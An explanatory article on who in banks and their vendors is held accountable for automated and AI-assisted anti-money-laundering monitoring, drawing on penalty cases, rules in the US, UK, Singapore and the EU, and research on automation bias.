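Recent penalties have mostly fallen on firms. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty on a broker-dealer for violating anti-money-laundering law and its second action against that firm. In July, Swedbank and its New York branch agreed to pay $50 million to the state's financial regulator for withholding information from an investigation, not for the underlying controls. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for telling the regulator about a known gap, which the executives at TD Bank failed to do.

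Customers also need someone who can answer them. On 2 September 2026, five American agencies clarified that a bank may not reveal a SAR but may discuss the facts behind it. The bank may, for example, ask where money came from or tell a customer that an account closure may relate to suspected fraud. An American bank therefore can't use SAR secrecy to justify never asking the importer about the sixty payers.

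### New York's annual certification

New York goes further than the federal agencies in requiring named people to vouch for the system. Part 504 of its financial regulator's rules, in force since 2017, covers state-licensed banks, branches of foreign banks, money transmitters and cheque cashers. Each must maintain programmes to monitor transactions and to filter payments against sanctions lists. Its board or a senior officer must certify by 15 April every year that, to the best of their knowledge, both programmes comply.

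The rule specifies the work that must support the signature. The firm must identify its data sources, check that data reach the monitoring system completely and accurately, test the detection logic before and after launch, and document its thresholds and assumptions. It must also have a process for selecting vendors and written procedures that identify who decides which alerts lead to a report. When it finds something that needs material improvement, it must document the problem and the planned remedy.

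A certifying officer who took Part 504's data requirement seriously would have asked which payments never reached the system, a question TD Bank did not ask. But Part 504 does not cover national banks such as TD Bank and U.S. Bank.

The regulator's first draft was stricter. Under it, an officer who filed a false certification could have faced criminal penalties, and firms could not have changed their monitoring to make up for a shortage of staff to review the alerts. Banks objected, and the final rule contains neither provision. The ban on such changes closely matched U.S. Bank's conduct, but taken literally it would also have made honest prioritising unlawful. Requiring firms to tell the certifying officer about the trade-off would have been a better compromise.

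### Hong Kong, Britain, Singapore and the EU

The HKMA's 2019 principles on AI make the board and senior management accountable for the outcomes of AI applications. A bank therefore cannot blame its software, but the principles are too general to identify which executive should have noticed a bad threshold. Most institutions' model governance does not fully connect their lines of defence, so a board may also be accountable for a system without receiving a joined-up report on it.

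Britain's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes named individuals accountable. Regulators approve the people in the most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. One senior manager must take responsibility for the firm's policies against financial crime. The money laundering reporting officer, who decides whether to report suspicions, also holds a regulated senior role. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it must prove that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position.

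No senior role exists specifically for AI. The reporting officer may be responsible for decisions on alerts and the head of operations for the technology, so a bank has to write down which of them answers for an AI agent that falls under both. Most payment and electronic-money firms are outside the regime, although many rely heavily on automated review.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Boards and senior managers would oversee the risk, and each firm would keep an inventory of its AI and assess every use by its impact, complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The proposal covers generative AI and agents, which the American guidance of April 2026 leaves out. Reliance is a useful measure for alert review because banks can use the same triage model in different ways. A bank that uses it only to sort the queue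 relies on it much less than one that uses it to close alerts.

From July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation requires a firm to appoint a member of its management body as compliance manager, responsible for ensuring that the firm complies, while a compliance officer runs the policies day to day and reports suspicions to the financial intelligence unit. The regulation also requires the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority to write guidelines on transaction monitoring by 10 July 2026. It leaves open who may approve automatic closure, and the guidelines are the natural place to settle that.

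In its July 2025 opinion on money-laundering risks, the European Banking Authority reported that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its database involved improper use of compliance technology. It placed the fault with the firms that chose and ran the products, citing weak in-house expertise and oversight and the hurried installation of ready-made products. The figure does not establish that firms with such technology fail more often than others, because nearly every large firm has some.

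### A penalty on one officer

In March 2020, FinCEN fined U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 for his part in the bank's practice of limiting alerts according to its staffing. He had overseen the bank's anti-money-laundering function. FinCEN found that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the limits, and that staff had told him they were short-handed, but that he did not do enough to fix either problem.

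FinCEN penalised him for a control he had the authority to change, after people had told him what was wrong with it. He had not closed any of the alerts himself. The investigators who read only the alerts they received had no comparable authority, and neither did the employee whose tests kept finding suspicious customers below the threshold.

The case is less impressive as a deterrent. The fine was about 0.25% of the $185 million penalty that FinCEN had imposed on the bank, and it came more than ten years after the tests of October 2009. An executive benefits this year from keeping staff costs down, while a penalty may come after retirement or not at all. The incentive would be stronger if the bank could withhold part of an executive's pay for several years and reduce the withheld amount when a warning about missed cases goes unanswered.

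### The approver as someone to blame

Critics of human oversight argue that a named approver often serves only to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

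In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety driver, who was employed to watch the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Federal investigators concluded that a phone had distracted the driver. They also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for lacking measures against the complacency that automation produces. The driver was at fault, but only the company could have changed the conditions in which any driver's attention was likely to fail.

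An analyst approving AI-prepared cases may be in the same position. Suppose the bank expects 120 approvals in an eight-hour shift. That leaves four minutes for each, although an ordinary investigation takes half an hour. Under the bank's procedure, the analyst "reviews all evidence". If a case later turns out badly, the log contains the analyst's name but no record that the target made a full review impossible, which makes the bank less likely to find the cause.

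People behave differently when they know they will have to explain themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 using a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants held accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions showed less automation bias than others. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability concluded that the effect depends on the conditions. People think more carefully if they know before deciding that they must justify their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinion they can't guess. Otherwise, they may just look for the answer the audience wants or defend what they have already done.

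These findings came mostly from laboratories, and bank staff face pressures that volunteers do not. But they suggest why a signature collected after the decision does little, while a re-review in which the analyst has to explain a choice may do more. They also support judging analysts by their process, so an analyst who asked for invoices, checked them against the payments and was deceived by a good forgery should not be blamed.

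Accountability also has to cover both kinds of error. Suppose an analyst expects 100 times as much blame for closing a true case as for escalating a harmless one. If p is the probability that an alert is true, the analyst is better off escalating whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p exceeds about 1%. In the earlier example 4.3% of alerts were true, so this analyst would escalate even an average alert. The bank's log would look careful even though almost no review had taken place, and innocent customers would be harmed by escalations made to protect the analyst from blame.

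The critics are right about approvers who lack power, but not about owners who have it. The U.S. Bank officer could have changed the limits or told the board why the bank would not, while the analyst with four minutes could do neither. A bank can test its arrangements by asking, for each person on its list of duties, what that person could have done differently last month and whom they would have told. If the person could have done nothing differently, the bank should give them more power or move the duty to someone else.

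### Outside vendors

Many firms buy their monitoring from a vendor. A contract can make the vendor pay for some losses, but it doesn't transfer the firm's legal duties. Under American interagency guidance from 2023, a bank that uses a third party is as responsible for complying with the law as if it did the work itself. U.S. Bank had set its system to produce a fixed number of alerts because its vendor recommended it, but the vendor's recommendation did not protect the bank.

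Under the EU regulation, from July 2027 a firm can outsource much of the work, but it must itself decide whether to accept a customer, set the customer's risk profile and approve the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. It must also file its own SARs, apart from a limited exception within a corporate group. A vendor may therefore propose a threshold, but somebody at the firm must approve it. If the firm simply accepts the default setting, it is unclear what that person has approved.

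In 2023 a British regulator fined TSB Bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise a supplier. The supplier, a company in the same banking group, built and ran the computer platform to which TSB moved its customers in 2018. Failures kept many of them from using their accounts, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. The officer had relied on the supplier's assurances about its subcontractors' readiness without getting enough evidence to support them. The same could easily happen to a compliance manager who accepts a vendor's statement that its AI agent has been validated.

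The 2026 American guidance accepts that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and performance, monitor it and compare its outputs with real outcomes. Unlike the old guidance, it does not explicitly call for a contingency plan in case the vendor fails, but a bank that uses automatic closure still needs one.

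Secrecy about the code is a smaller obstacle than it seems, since the most informative tests need only the inputs and the outputs. The contract has to allow those tests:

| What the contract allows | What the firm can then do |
|---|---|
| Running its own cases through the live version | Test planted cases and unusual ones that the vendor has never seen |
| Advance notice of changes, with the old version still available | Run both versions on the same alerts |
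| Copies of every input, score and search in the firm's own storage | Reconstruct a decision after the contract ends |
| Switching the system off without a penalty | Rehearse the return to manual review |

Suppose a vendor updates its triage model and the share of alerts it closes rises from 48% to 61%. On 20,880 alerts, that is about 2,700 more closed without anyone reading them. The vendor reports that accuracy has improved, but its figure is an average across 40 client banks and may not hold for this firm's customers. If the firm has both versions, its analysts can investigate a random 300 of the alerts that only the new one closes. If they find no true case and can be trusted to recognise one, the update probably closes fewer than 27 true cases among the 2,700. The head of compliance then has a basis for approving the change.

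A firm that can't run this comparison has let the vendor set its tolerance for missed cases. The firm will still have to explain the result, but the vendor may be the only party with the data to do so.
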